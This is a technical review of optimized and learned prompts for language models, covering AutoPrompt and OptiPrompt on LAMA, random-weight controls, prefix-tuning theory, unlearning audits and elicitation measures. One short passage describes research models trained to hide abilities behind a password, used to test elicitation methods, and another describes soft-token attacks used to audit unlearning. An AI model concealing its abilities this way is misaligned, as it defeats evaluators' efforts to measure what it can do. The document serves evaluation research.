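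Five tokens from BERT's vocabulary can carry at most about 74 bits, far too few to list hundreds of answers, though the 15 bits in a single token are enough to name one common answer. Five soft prompt vectors for the smaller BERT contain 3,840 numbers and can carry much more information.

Jiang and colleagues and Shin and colleagues both kept their training facts separate from the test facts, but a prompt could still gain accuracy by favoring answers that were common in both sets. Jiang and colleagues noticed that French was the answer for more than half of the people in the native-language relation, so they also calculated accuracy separately for each answer and averaged the results. On this stricter measure, always giving the most common answer scores 2.2 percent instead of 22.0.

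### Patterns in the training facts

In the paper that introduced OptiPrompt, Zhong and colleagues tested the unstated assumption that optimized prompts only draw out knowledge the model already has. Their soft prompts raised the score on LAMA, the benchmark of factual statements, from AutoPrompt's 42.2 percent to 48.6 percent. They wanted to know how much of this the training facts could explain without a language model.

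Always giving the most common answer in the training facts scored 17.3 percent. A Naive Bayes classifier, which also looks at the words in the subject's name, scored 24.6. For a subject with tokens w₁ to wₙ, it chooses the answer o with the highest value of

Pr(o | relation) × Pr(o | w₁) × … × Pr(o | wₙ)

and estimates these probabilities by counting training facts. It scored 59.6 percent on the "member of" relation, apparently by learning that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. On manufacturers it scored 62.0 percent, because the maker's name is often part of the product's name, as in "Chevrolet Impala". BERT with hand-written templates scored 31.1 percent overall, only 6.5 points more than this simple classifier.

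Zhong and colleagues then checked whether prompts could exploit such patterns. They gave all of BERT's weights random values, so that it contained no facts, and optimized prompts for this network. These are the results on a slightly reduced version of the test:

| Method | Pre-trained BERT | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 44.6 | 0.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 50.8 | 19.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.9 | 19.8 |

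OptiPrompt got about a fifth of the facts right with a network that contained no factual knowledge. Nearly all of these correct answers came from repeating the most common answer for a relation. For native languages, always giving that answer was right 60.1 percent of the time.

Another control randomized only the embeddings and kept the trained layers. Both methods found prompts that produced some correct answers. On the "member of" relation, OptiPrompt reached 45.8 percent accuracy. The most common answer accounted for only 2.2 points of that, so OptiPrompt must have learned something from the subjects' names.

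AutoPrompt may have scored zero with random weights because the search is harder on an untrained network, so the score does not prove that its strings carry no information about the answers. With the pre-trained BERT, AutoPrompt's strings for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95 percent of the time. For the relation "position held", the string "explorers voting municipal → consecrated" made BERT answer "bishop" for every test item. Shin and colleagues' ban on proper nouns and training answers did not prevent this, because the string contains neither. They acknowledged that their prompts often just made the most common label more probable.

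This changes the meaning of some of AutoPrompt's largest gains. For the kind of music a person plays, its string nearly always produced "jazz", and always answering "jazz" would score about the same 55.4 percent. For continents, always answering "Antarctica" would score 72.3 percent, slightly more than the 70.4 that Shin and colleagues reported. (Zhong and colleagues got 78.6 percent when they ran the published continent prompt themselves.)

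Prompts in ordinary English can have the same effect. With the hand-written template "[X] has the position of ___", BERT answered "bishop" 9.5 percent of the time. LPAQA, the collection of mined and paraphrased prompts, has a version with "a" before the blank, which raised the figure to 50.9 percent. The correct answer was "bishop" in only 27.3 percent of cases.

### Easy and hard facts

To see where the gains came from, Zhong and colleagues divided the test facts into easy and hard ones. They called a fact easy if at least one of three models trained on the training facts could predict it. The models were the Naive Bayes classifier and two fine-tuned versions of BERT, one that started with random embeddings and one that started with all weights random. This gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. The table shows accuracy with the pre-trained BERT, averaged over relations.

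| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beat the hand-written templates by 26.7 points on easy facts but by only 2.4 on hard ones. Most of its advantage therefore came on facts whose answers could have been learned from the training facts. OptiPrompt's lead was also larger on easy facts, but it still beat the templates by 8.7 points on hard ones. For example, it correctly predicted that the politician Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo, while AutoPrompt predicted Copenhagen and LPAQA predicted London, the most common answer in the training facts.

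The split cannot show where any single answer came from. BERT may have stored many of the easy facts too, since it got 41.5 percent of them right with hand-written templates, without any fitting. A hard fact may also follow a pattern that all three models missed.

Scores on the hard facts may also understate BERT's knowledge. Facts with the most common answers are mostly in the easy group, so a prompt that keeps repeating one answer does badly on the hard group. For the instruments people play, AutoPrompt's string nearly always produced "piano" and got 0.8 percent of the hard facts right. The hand-written template got 7.5 percent, so it drew out knowledge that the optimized prompt missed.

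The random-weight control also helps compare models. OptiPrompt scored 1.9 points higher with the larger BERT than with the smaller one, but when both had random weights, it scored slightly lower with the larger one. The larger network was therefore no better at exploiting the training facts, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that it may really have stored 1 or 2 percent more of the facts in LAMA.

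### Tests of grammatical knowledge

Researchers have also used trained prefixes to measure what a model knows about language. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) gave the smallest GPT-2 a sentence and one or two phrases from it, and trained a prefix to make the model output the right label. They compared this with a two-layer probe trained on GPT-2's activations, and repeated both tests on GPT-2 with random weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

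| Task | Prefix, pre-trained | Prefix, random | Probe, pre-trained | Probe, random | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.3 | 13.1 | 94.0 | 47.9 | 12.6 |
| Type of phrase | 86.7 | 36.0 | 82.1 | 45.2 | 35.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.8 | 15.9 | 88.4 | 35.9 | 15.9 |
| Role in relation to a verb | 85.5 | 33.4 | 84.1 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 90.5 | 78.3 | 87.1 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

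With random weights, the prefix did little or no better than always choosing the most common label, while the probe learned a good deal on four of the five tasks. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that prefixes learn little on their own and mostly extract what GPT-2 already contains.

A different control gave the opposite result. Each distinct word was assigned a random part of speech, and new prefixes and probes were trained on these labels. With pre-trained GPT-2, the prefix reached 74.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.6 percent for the two-layer probe and 48.8 percent for a linear one. With random weights in GPT-2, the prefix's accuracy on the same labels fell to 7.7 percent.

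Li and colleagues concluded that this kind of control depends on the model's activations as well as the probe. But the result weakens their case for prefixes. GPT-2 could not have known the random labels, so the prefix must have supplied them, presumably by using GPT-2's ability to tell words apart. A prefix that learns almost nothing with a random network can therefore add a lot of information to a trained one. Size may be part of the reason, since a prefix with 200 positions has about 3.7 million numbers in this model, roughly a thousand times as many as OptiPrompt's five vectors.

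### Removed knowledge

The lower-bound argument has reappeared in research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a trained model without training a new one. To check whether the information is gone, researchers have trained soft prompts to recover it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes an experiment in which soft prompts recovered supposedly deleted data better than searched token strings did.

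Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of audit in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, because a model should know the answers only after training on TOFU. For each question, they trained soft prompt vectors until the model produced the known answer, doubling the number of vectors whenever this failed.

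Llama 2 needed an average of 2.95 vectors per answer after training on TOFU, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after seven different unlearning methods. A copy never trained on TOFU needed 3.07, so the audit would have "recovered" facts that this copy never had. None of the differences was statistically significant, and with longer training one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

Chen and colleagues also made the models produce strings of random characters. One vector was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400, although some runs needed several restarts. A random string of 150 characters, each drawn from 94 possibilities, contains about 980 bits of information. Such a string was almost certainly not in the model's training data, so the information must have come from the vector.

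These soft prompts were tested on an easier task than OptiPrompt's, because each had to produce only the answer it was trained on, whereas OptiPrompt uses one prompt per relation and tests it on new facts. The random strings therefore show how much a prompt can add, but not that OptiPrompt stored its test answers in the same way.

Searched token strings have less room for hidden answers, and Chen and colleagues suggest they might suit audits better. *SoK* cites a study that recovered 54 percent of supposedly forgotten knowledge with GCG, the gradient-guided token search. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often GCG gets the same answers from a model that never learned them.

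*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if a developer hides information with an added prompt and leaves the weights alone, an auditor with full access can recover it just by removing the prompt. If the developer has changed the weights, it remains difficult to tell whether the information is gone or still encoded in them.

### Measuring how much a prompt adds

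Every learned prompt adds some information, but a model may need only a little. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes measuring a model's distance from an ability by the smallest number of soft prompt vectors that brings the loss below a chosen threshold. An ability that takes one vector is easy to reach, while a model that needs hundreds may be missing most of what the task requires.

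Nordby tested this on small Pythia models. In the smallest, which has 70 million weights, a prompt of four vectors reduced the loss for repeating a token from 19.1 to 0.0004. When the task was predicting chess moves, adding vectors kept reducing the loss until the prompt had about 512, and even the best model struggled to write legal moves. Nordby suggests that these models had no real chess ability, and that the prompts used unrelated parts of the network to improve surface features such as the format of the moves.

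The number of vectors is only a rough measure, because most of Nordby's training runs stopped before converging, and Chen and colleagues needed fewer vectors when they trained longer. Nordby prefers soft prompts to LoRA because changing a model's internal operation might introduce new abilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* instead counts optimizing a soft prompt as fine-tuning for a specific capability. The random strings support this classification because they show that a soft prompt can also introduce something new.

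Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the added information in bits. Their excess description length, or EDL, is

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i just before the model learns from it, n is the number of examples, and L is the average loss on new examples after training. Suppose a model trains on 100 yes-or-no questions. If its losses add up to 30 bits and it ends with a loss of 0.1 bits per new question, the EDL is 30 − 100 × 0.1 = 20 bits. If the labels are random, the model needs about one bit per question before and after training, so the EDL is about zero.

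*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough to elicit it. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of a pre-trained model's performance gap. These experiments trained model parameters, so the figures may not apply to soft prompts.

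Even a prompt that adds little information can raise a score without eliciting knowledge. For example, it takes only a few bits to make "bishop" the default answer, which helps on a test where "bishop" is often correct. Donoway and colleagues describe a similar problem with answer formats, which a model learns quickly, before it improves at the task. They recommend measuring the loss only on the part of the output that contains the answer.

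### Controls for a claim of elicitation

To claim that a prompt elicits knowledge, researchers need to show that the same optimization fails on a model without that knowledge. The best comparison is a model with the same general training but without the relevant facts, such as the copy of Llama 2 that had not been trained on TOFU. For LAMA, this would mean training another BERT on text with the relevant facts removed. Using a network with random weights takes less compute but gives weaker evidence, because prompts can exploit a trained network in ways that fail on a random one.

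The test also has to use questions that the prompt was not trained on, and the prompt needs to score higher than a simple classifier fitted to the same training data. Reporting accuracy separately for each answer would reveal a prompt that makes the model always answer "bishop". Training a prompt of the same size on random labels, with the pre-trained model, gives a rough idea of how much information the prompt could have supplied by itself.

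Failed searches need a control too. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models with hidden abilities that a password reveals. These models are known to have the ability, so a failed search counts against the search method.

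## What a learned prompt can change in a frozen model

Within a single layer, a prompt can reduce how much a model attends to the input, but it cannot change how the model divides its attention among the input's tokens. Over several layers, a prompt can do more, and researchers disagree about how much.

### Inside one attention layer

Consider one position in the input, with query q. Its attention weight on another input position t is exp(q·kₜ / √d), divided by the sum of such terms over all the input positions it can see. Call this sum C. A prefix adds keys of its own, whose terms have the sum S. The terms for the input stay the same, but the sum they are divided by grows from C to C + S. The prefix therefore gets the share

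λ = S / (C + S)

and every weight on the input shrinks by the same factor, 1 − λ. The output becomes

new output = (1 − λ) × old output + λ × prefix output

where the prefix output is the weighted average of the prefix's values, as if the position attended to nothing else.

Suppose two input tokens have attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 8 and 4, so the output is 7. If a prefix takes half the attention, the weights fall to 0.375 and 0.125, but their ratio is still 3 to 1. If the prefix has a value of −1, the output becomes 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3. Full fine-tuning could change the matrices that produce the queries and keys, and so make the second token count for more than the first, which no prefix can do within the same layer.

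The share λ depends on the query, so a prefix can have a large effect at some positions and almost none at others. A prefix with one position always pulls the output toward the same vector. A longer prefix pulls it toward a mixture of several vectors, and the mixture can vary with the query. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) found that the mixture hardly varied in their tests. They suspect this is because the model computes both a key and a value from each trained vector, which places conflicting requirements on that vector. That explanation would not apply to Li and Liang's version, which trains keys and values separately.

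### Later layers

The next layer computes its queries and keys from activations that the prefix has already changed, so its attention ratios can change too. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let aᵢ be the first layer's old output at position i, m the value of a one-position prefix, and λᵢ the share of attention that position i gives to the prefix. Let s(u, v) be the score that the second layer computes for a query from u and a key from v. The score of position j for position i becomes

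(1 − λᵢ)(1 − λⱼ) s(aᵢ, aⱼ) + λᵢ(1 − λⱼ) s(m, aⱼ) + (1 − λᵢ)λⱼ s(aᵢ, m) + λᵢλⱼ s(m, m)

The first term is the old score, scaled down. The second term depends on the content of position j, so the prefix can direct attention toward tokens of a certain kind. Suppose every λ is 0.5 and two tokens have old scores of 1.1 and 0, which give attention weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If s(m, aⱼ) is 0 for the first token and 4 for the second, the new scores are 0.275 and 1.0, plus a constant that does not affect the weights. The second token now gets about twice as much attention as the first.

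Full fine-tuning is still more flexible, because it can change the function s and therefore how any two tokens interact. The prefix only rescales that interaction and adds terms that each involve the content of one position. The derivation leaves out the feed-forward layers, which would make the prefix's effects more complex.

It also does not fully cover prompts placed after the input, such as AutoPrompt's trigger tokens, because their activations in later layers depend on the input. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether such prompts can do more.

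### Prefixes as adapters

He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, had already derived the mixing formula and used it to describe a prefix as a kind of adapter. An adapter changes an activation h to

h + f(hW₁)W₂

where W₁ compresses h to a few numbers, f is a simple nonlinear function, and W₂ expands the result to full length. If x is the input to an attention layer and h its output, a prefix changes h to

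(1 − λ)h + λ softmax(xW₁)W₂

Here W₁ combines the frozen query matrix with the prefix's keys, W₂ contains the prefix's values, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. The number of prefix positions corresponds to the size of the adapter's compressed vector.

A prefix differs from an adapter in several ways. It computes its correction from the layer's input instead of its output, and it corrects only attention, while an adapter can also correct the feed-forward layers. A prefix also acts separately on each attention head, one of the parallel computations in a layer. In a model with 1,024-number activations and 16 heads, each head's output has 64 dimensions, so 64 prefix positions are enough to span it. An adapter would need a compressed vector of 1,024 numbers to span the whole output. He and colleagues recombined such design choices into new methods that matched full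 fine-tuning on four tasks with fewer parameters than earlier methods.

On this view, a prefix is a small trained network inside a frozen one. This may explain why, in grammar tests by Li and colleagues, prefixes did better than separate probes on a trained GPT-2 but worse on one with random weights. They suggest that a prefix depends more on what the model has learned than a probe does, because the prefix works inside the model's layers.

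### Existing skills and new ones

Petrov and colleagues start from nearly the same formula but emphasize the limits of prompts. They argue that a prompt can bring out or combine skills a model learned in its original training, but may fail to teach a task that needs new attention patterns.

A transformer with one layer and one attention head was first trained to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91 percent accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy. Using a one-position prefix instead of fine-tuning gave 0 percent accuracy, because the model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first and the prefix could not reverse this.

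Another one-layer model learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two. Its training data contained equal numbers of examples of each task and did not indicate which task to do. With a one-position prefix trained for one of these tasks, the model did that task with 90 to 98 percent accuracy. Its activations at the last input position formed a separate cluster for each prefix, so the prefix seems to select which task the model does.

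In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a 12-position prefix learned to combine two of them, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93 percent accuracy. But accuracy was only 1 percent on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. In a four-layer model, LoRA learned this counting task with 92 percent accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of parameters got 0 percent. A shortage of parameters therefore doesn't explain the failure, although gradient descent may have missed a prefix that works.

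These models had learned at most four tasks, whereas a large language model has learned many skills that a prompt could combine. Petrov and colleagues say they don't know how far their results apply to such models. An earlier version of the abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but the later version says "potentially less expressive".

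In their paper on PrefixMemory-Tuning, Wang and colleagues report that prefixes substantially change the attention patterns of large models, and that longer prefixes change them more. This is consistent with the formula, which fixes the ratios only within a layer. The prefixes still performed poorly, but probably not because they were unable to change attention.

Wang and colleagues instead blame the fact that the prefix and the input share a fixed amount of attention, which is split partly according to their lengths. If every position had the same attention score, a ten-position prefix would get half the attention with a ten-token input and 1 percent with a 990-token input.

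### Networks built to follow any prompt

Some theorems show that a frozen transformer can compute almost any function if it gets the right prompt. Most of them let the mathematician choose the frozen weights, so they don't necessarily contradict these limits.

Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a single soft prompt vector can set the output token for every one-token input. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign an output to each input, but only three possible one-token prompts, so those prompts can select at most three of the 27. The soft prompt vector is a lookup table that lists the output for each input. The network only has to find the entry for its input, which requires no new attention pattern.

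Even in an ordinary model, a vector can control the output more finely than a token can. LLaMA-7B produced 24,426 different completions when prompted with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn. By varying one vector, Petrov and colleagues found 46,812 different ten-token outputs without searching exhaustively.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) extends the lookup idea to Lipschitz functions, which are continuous functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. It then assigns each function its own prompt and constructs a transformer that uses the prompt as an index. For any error tolerance, some such transformer can approximate every function in the class.

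In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved that one attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function. For functions that turn one sequence into another, their construction needs a number of layers proportional to the sequence's length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a related result for one attention layer and two feed-forward layers. But *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) points out that the 2024 proof does not show that training could find such prefixes in practice.

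In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) removed the need for specially chosen weights. They proved that a one-layer attention network with random weights can almost surely approximate any function in a broad class, given the right soft prompt.

Their proof uses a classical statistical method that estimates a function's value at x from its known values y₁ to yₙ at the points x₁ to xₙ. The estimate is an average in which yᵢ has a weight proportional to

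exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

so that nearby points count most, and h determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Attention also computes an average with exponential weights. Hsu and Lai solve linear equations to find one prompt vector for each known point, so that its value represents yᵢ and its attention score reproduces the exponent. They also raise all the prompt's scores until λ is close to 1, which nearly eliminates the input's attention to itself.

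The prompt stores a table of examples, which can become very long. Making the error bound ten times smaller takes about 32 times as many vectors for Lipschitz functions of one variable, and about a million times as many for those of ten variables. Because the input is a single vector, the task never requires a new way of relating one input token to another. The theorem therefore does not refute Petrov and colleagues' argument about attention patterns.

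### Datasets that no prompt can fit

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also proved that, for a one-layer transformer meeting certain conditions, there is a two-example dataset that no soft prompt of any length can make the model fit.

Both examples end in the same token, and the proof concerns the output at that position. The query there is the same in both examples, so the prefix output, b, is also the same. Let a₁ and a₂ be the old attention outputs in the two examples, and t₁ and t₂ the outputs needed for the right answers. By the mixing formula, the new output is always on the line segment between the old output and b. To reach both t₁ and t₂, the prompt must therefore put b on both the ray from a₁ through t₁ and the ray from a₂ through t₂.

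In two dimensions, suppose a₁ = (0, 0), t₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and t₂ = (1, 2). The first ray is horizontal and the second starts above it and slopes upward, so they never meet and no prompt can reach both targets. A longer prompt gives more choices for b, but none of them can lie on both rays.

The theorem assumes that the attention matrices have full rank and that the feed-forward layer can produce the desired answers. It also requires embeddings with enough dimensions to construct rays that do not intersect. Four dimensions are enough if the feed-forward layer never gives the same output for two different inputs.

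In experiments on three such datasets, the error stopped falling once the prompt reached a certain length. Training the feed-forward layer, either directly or with LoRA, reduced the error almost to zero. The proof covers only one layer, and Wang, Chauhan and colleagues list an extension to several layers as future work.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues have a different theorem for deeper networks. If no layer's attention or feed-forward block can amplify the difference between two inputs, two different inputs never produce exactly the same output, so no prompt can fit a dataset that requires them to. The condition holds only if the prompt vectors are not too large, and when the researchers trained a soft prompt for LLaMA 7B, its vectors kept growing until the loss leveled off. The theorem also has little bearing on classification, where two reviews can get the same label without identical outputs,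 as long as that label is the most probable one for both.

### Coin flips

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) studies the limits of prompts by treating a prompt as evidence. A model trained on many kinds of sequences learns to infer a sequence's kind from its beginning, and a prompt influences that inference.

They trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a different coin, whose probability of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best possible predictor for such data gives the next flip a probability of heads of

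(h + 1) / (n + 2)

after h heads in n flips. A discrete prompt is then a series of invented flips. To prepare the predictor for a coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time, one could use a prompt with one head and five tails, which gives (1 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 25 percent.

Genewein and colleagues tested all 64 possible sequences of six flips as prompts for this coin, and none gave optimal predictions. A soft prompt of six vectors gave optimal predictions in both a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The vectors put the networks into internal states that no sequence of six flips could produce.

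In the next task, each sequence came from one of two coins, chosen at random. One coin had a 20 percent chance of heads and the other had an 80 percent chance. Soft prompts improved the predictions, but no prompt of any kind made them optimal, and extending the prompts to 25 vectors did not help. Full fine-tuning succeeded with both networks, as did LoRA with the transformer.

For discrete prompts, the formula explains why. After one head, the chance of another should be 68 percent, because the 80 percent coin is now four times as likely as the other. After ten heads, it should be almost exactly 80 percent. With no prompt, the formula gives 67 percent after one head, which is nearly right, but 92 percent after ten. A prompt of three heads and three tails lowers the prediction after ten heads to 78 percent, but it also lowers the prediction after one head to 56 percent. More generally, invented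 flips can make the predictor more certain about a coin's bias, but they cannot make it assign high probability to two separate values and low probability to everything in between.

This argument does not apply to soft prompts, because they are not flips that the network could have seen in training. Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility that soft prompts could reprogram a model for any task, but in their experiments soft prompts had the same limitation that the theory predicts for discrete prompts.

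A soft prompt also made an untrained transformer with random weights predict the two-coin mixture fairly well, though its predictions got worse quickly after 50 flips, the length used to train the prompt. This fits Hsu and Lai's theorem. But the result may not extend to language, because the task has only two tokens and prefixes for a GPT-2 with random weights learned almost nothing in the grammar tests.

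### Limits of discrete prompts

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved several results about prompts made of tokens. The first is that, given a transformer, a set of questions with answers, and a limit on the prompt's length, deciding whether any prompt achieves a chosen loss is NP-complete. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no method can do this efficiently in every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

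The proof turns an NP-complete logic puzzle into a transformer and a task for which a good prompt exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Finding a good prompt is this hard even when the task has a single question and answer. But these are worst cases with purpose-built transformers, so AutoPrompt may still find good prompts for ordinary models, though it cannot guarantee the best one.

Discrete prompts also cannot solve every task. For some sets of questions, no transformer can give every possible set of answers with low loss by changing only a prompt whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers. The proof uses two questions whose outputs from the model become more alike as the prompt gets longer. But if the answers have a maximum length, a transformer designed for the questions can produce any such answers with a suitable prompt.

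There are too few very short prompts for most longer answers to have one of their own. For example, there are far more possible ten-token answers than five-token prompts. A prompt much longer than the answer can make the model ignore the question, so that it tends to respond the same way to all questions with the same length and last token. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping the prompt's length proportional to the answer's.

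Their last result concerns new examples. Suppose a prompt of at most L tokens, from a vocabulary of T tokens, works on a certain fraction of N training examples. With probability 1 − δ, the fraction of new examples on which it works differs by at most

(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

To keep this difference below 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, a five-token prompt from BERT's vocabulary needs about 46,000 examples, and a ten-token prompt needs about 90,000. Yu and colleagues also proved that the number of examples must grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length in the worst case, though far fewer may be enough in ordinary cases. AutoPrompt used at most 1,000 facts per relation. With 1,000 examples, the bound for a five-token prompt is 68 points, which is too loose to be informative.

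### Tracing a prompt's effects

Aleksandrov and colleagues measured what optimized text, soft prompts and prefixes each change inside a model. They used the comment-labelling task on which Gemma 2 2B did best with a prefix and worst with optimized text. The optimized text came from GEPA, which uses a language model to revise an instruction repeatedly.

Much of GEPA's improvement was in the format of the answers. The task required the labels in a fixed order, and most of GEPA's advantage over the original instruction disappeared when the scoring ignored the order. Prompt tuning and prefix tuning kept their advantage, so they had changed which labels the model chose. With only the original instruction in the prompt, a linear classifier could already read most of the information for that choice from the model's middle layers, so the two methods did not have to supply all of it.

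Blocking attention to the optimized text, soft prompt or prefix returned performance to its original level. Aleksandrov and colleagues also tried an unoptimized control prompt of the same length. It changed the model's activations in similar ways but made performance worse, so a large change in activations is not evidence that a prompt is useful.

They then tried to reproduce a prefix's effect without the prefix. Adding its average effect to the activations at a single point worked no better than adding a random vector of the same size. Adding it at every position of the answer recovered only about 9 percent of the improvement. They had much more success with a correction that depends on the activation h in the last layer:

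h + Wh + b

where W is a trained matrix and b a trained vector. This recovered 89 percent of the improvement from prompt tuning and 79 percent of that from prefix tuning. With b alone, there was no improvement. Even if a prefix pushes the output of one attention layer in a nearly fixed direction, its effect by the last layer thus depends on the input. The success of the correction does not show that the prefix itself works this way, however.

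In some models, a prompt can also change which weights process a token. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Aleksandrov and colleagues tested two such models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. GEPA's prompts changed a few percent of the expert assignments for the tokens in the comments, while soft prompts and prefixes changed two to four times as many. Rerouting alone does not explain the improvement, because making the original model use the new assignments recovered little of it.

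gpt-oss normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but the soft prompts and prefixes trained on labels alone also made it answer directly. With a 100-vector soft prompt trained this way, its F1 score was 0.784, compared with 0.482 when the training preserved the reasoning. Without a learned prompt, answering directly lowered its F1 score from 0.629 to 0.495.

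## Whether learned prompts replaced hand-written ones

Learned prompts have not replaced hand-written ones. That seemed possible in 2021, because soft prompts matched full fine-tuning on T5-XXL while hand-written prompts for GPT-3 scored far lower. *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people still customize language models mainly with text, and argues that providers should let them use vector prompts. Belanec and colleagues note that developers who want to train on examples mostly use LoRA and rarely soft prompts. Prompt optimization is still an active field, but many newer methods have a language model rewrite the prompt in ordinary words, so a person can read and edit the result.

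### What each method requires

| Method | Labelled examples | Access for finding it | Access for using it | Computing time | Editing by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | None required | Text | Text | Little | Easy |
| Token search with gradients | Usually hundreds or more | Weights and gradients | Text | Hours to days on GPUs | Mostly guesswork |
| Soft prompt or prefix | Usually hundreds or more | Weights and gradients | A server that accepts vectors | Training through all the frozen layers | Impractical |
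| Prompt rewritten by a language model | Tens or more | Text | Text | Hundreds to thousands of model runs | Easy |
| LoRA | Usually hundreds or more | Weights and gradients | A server that loads the added matrices | Training through the model's layers | Impractical |

Soft prompts and LoRA matrices are also specific to the model they were trained on. If a provider replaces that model, the user has to train them again, whereas a text prompt can at least be tried on the new one.

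A written prompt is most valuable when labelled examples are scarce, because its writer already knows what the task is. Le Scao and Rush (2021) estimated this value in *How Many Data Points Is a Prompt Worth?* They fine-tuned models with either a hand-written prompt or a generic output layer and compared the results across many tasks and amounts of data. On average across classification tasks, a prompt was often worth hundreds of labelled examples. They trained the model's weights in both cases, so the figure measures how much a prompt helps training, and a frozen model might gain more or less. The advantage can shrink as data accumulate, as it did when Zhou and colleagues compared hand-written templates with AutoPrompt's.

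### Why people kept writing instructions

Hand-written prompts became more effective once developers began training models to follow instructions. In tests by Belanec and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 92.2 F1 on SST-2 with an instruction and no further training. In 2020, RoBERTa had needed AutoPrompt to reach 91.4 percent accuracy on the same task. Llama is also more than 20 times larger, so instruction training can't explain all of the improvement.

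On some tasks, further training made the model worse. With the instruction alone, the model scored 79.2 percent on the math problems in GSM8K, compared with 73.6 after prompt tuning and 69.1 after LoRA. The instruction alone also beat all seven training methods on two of the three code-writing datasets. Belanec and colleagues suggest that these methods teach the structure of a task but make longer answers less correct. Training helped a great deal on other tasks. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, LoRA raised F1 from 46.0 to 88.9.

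Limited access to models is another reason. Many of the best models are available only through an interface that keeps their weights private, as Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. Users of these models cannot compute gradients for a prompt, and usually cannot submit vectors as prompts either.

Text prompts are also easier to maintain than soft prompts. If a company changes its refund policy, an employee can edit one sentence of a customer-service prompt and check the new wording. With a soft prompt, someone would have to collect examples of the new policy, retrain the prompt and infer from tests whether the change had worked.

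### Competition from LoRA

Belanec and colleagues tested every method at the same low learning rate. P-tuning averaged 51.7 and prefix tuning 45.9, about as far behind LoRA's 80.1 as prompt tuning was. Some soft-prompt runs scored zero, mostly because the model gave the same answer to every question.

Belanec and colleagues also calculated a score that accounts for costs. It multiplies average performance by

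1 / (1 + M/C)

for each of three costs, where M is the measured cost and C a reference value. The costs are the number of trainable parameters, the extra computation when the model runs, and the memory used in training. Prompt tuning trained 409,600 parameters and LoRA 14.7 million, but prompt tuning had larger penalties for computation and memory. Its final score was 29.5, compared with 60.1 for LoRA.

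LoRA also works with more kinds of models. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* notes that LoRA does not depend on a model generating text from left to right after a prompt, so it suits diffusion language models as well.

At least one commercial service has moved away from soft prompts. IBM deprecated prompt tuning on its watsonx platform on 19 June 2025 and announced that it would withdraw the feature, according to its *What's new for watsonx as a Service*. By then customers could use prompt tuning with only two models, and IBM's *Choosing a foundation model to tune* listed LoRA as another tuning option.

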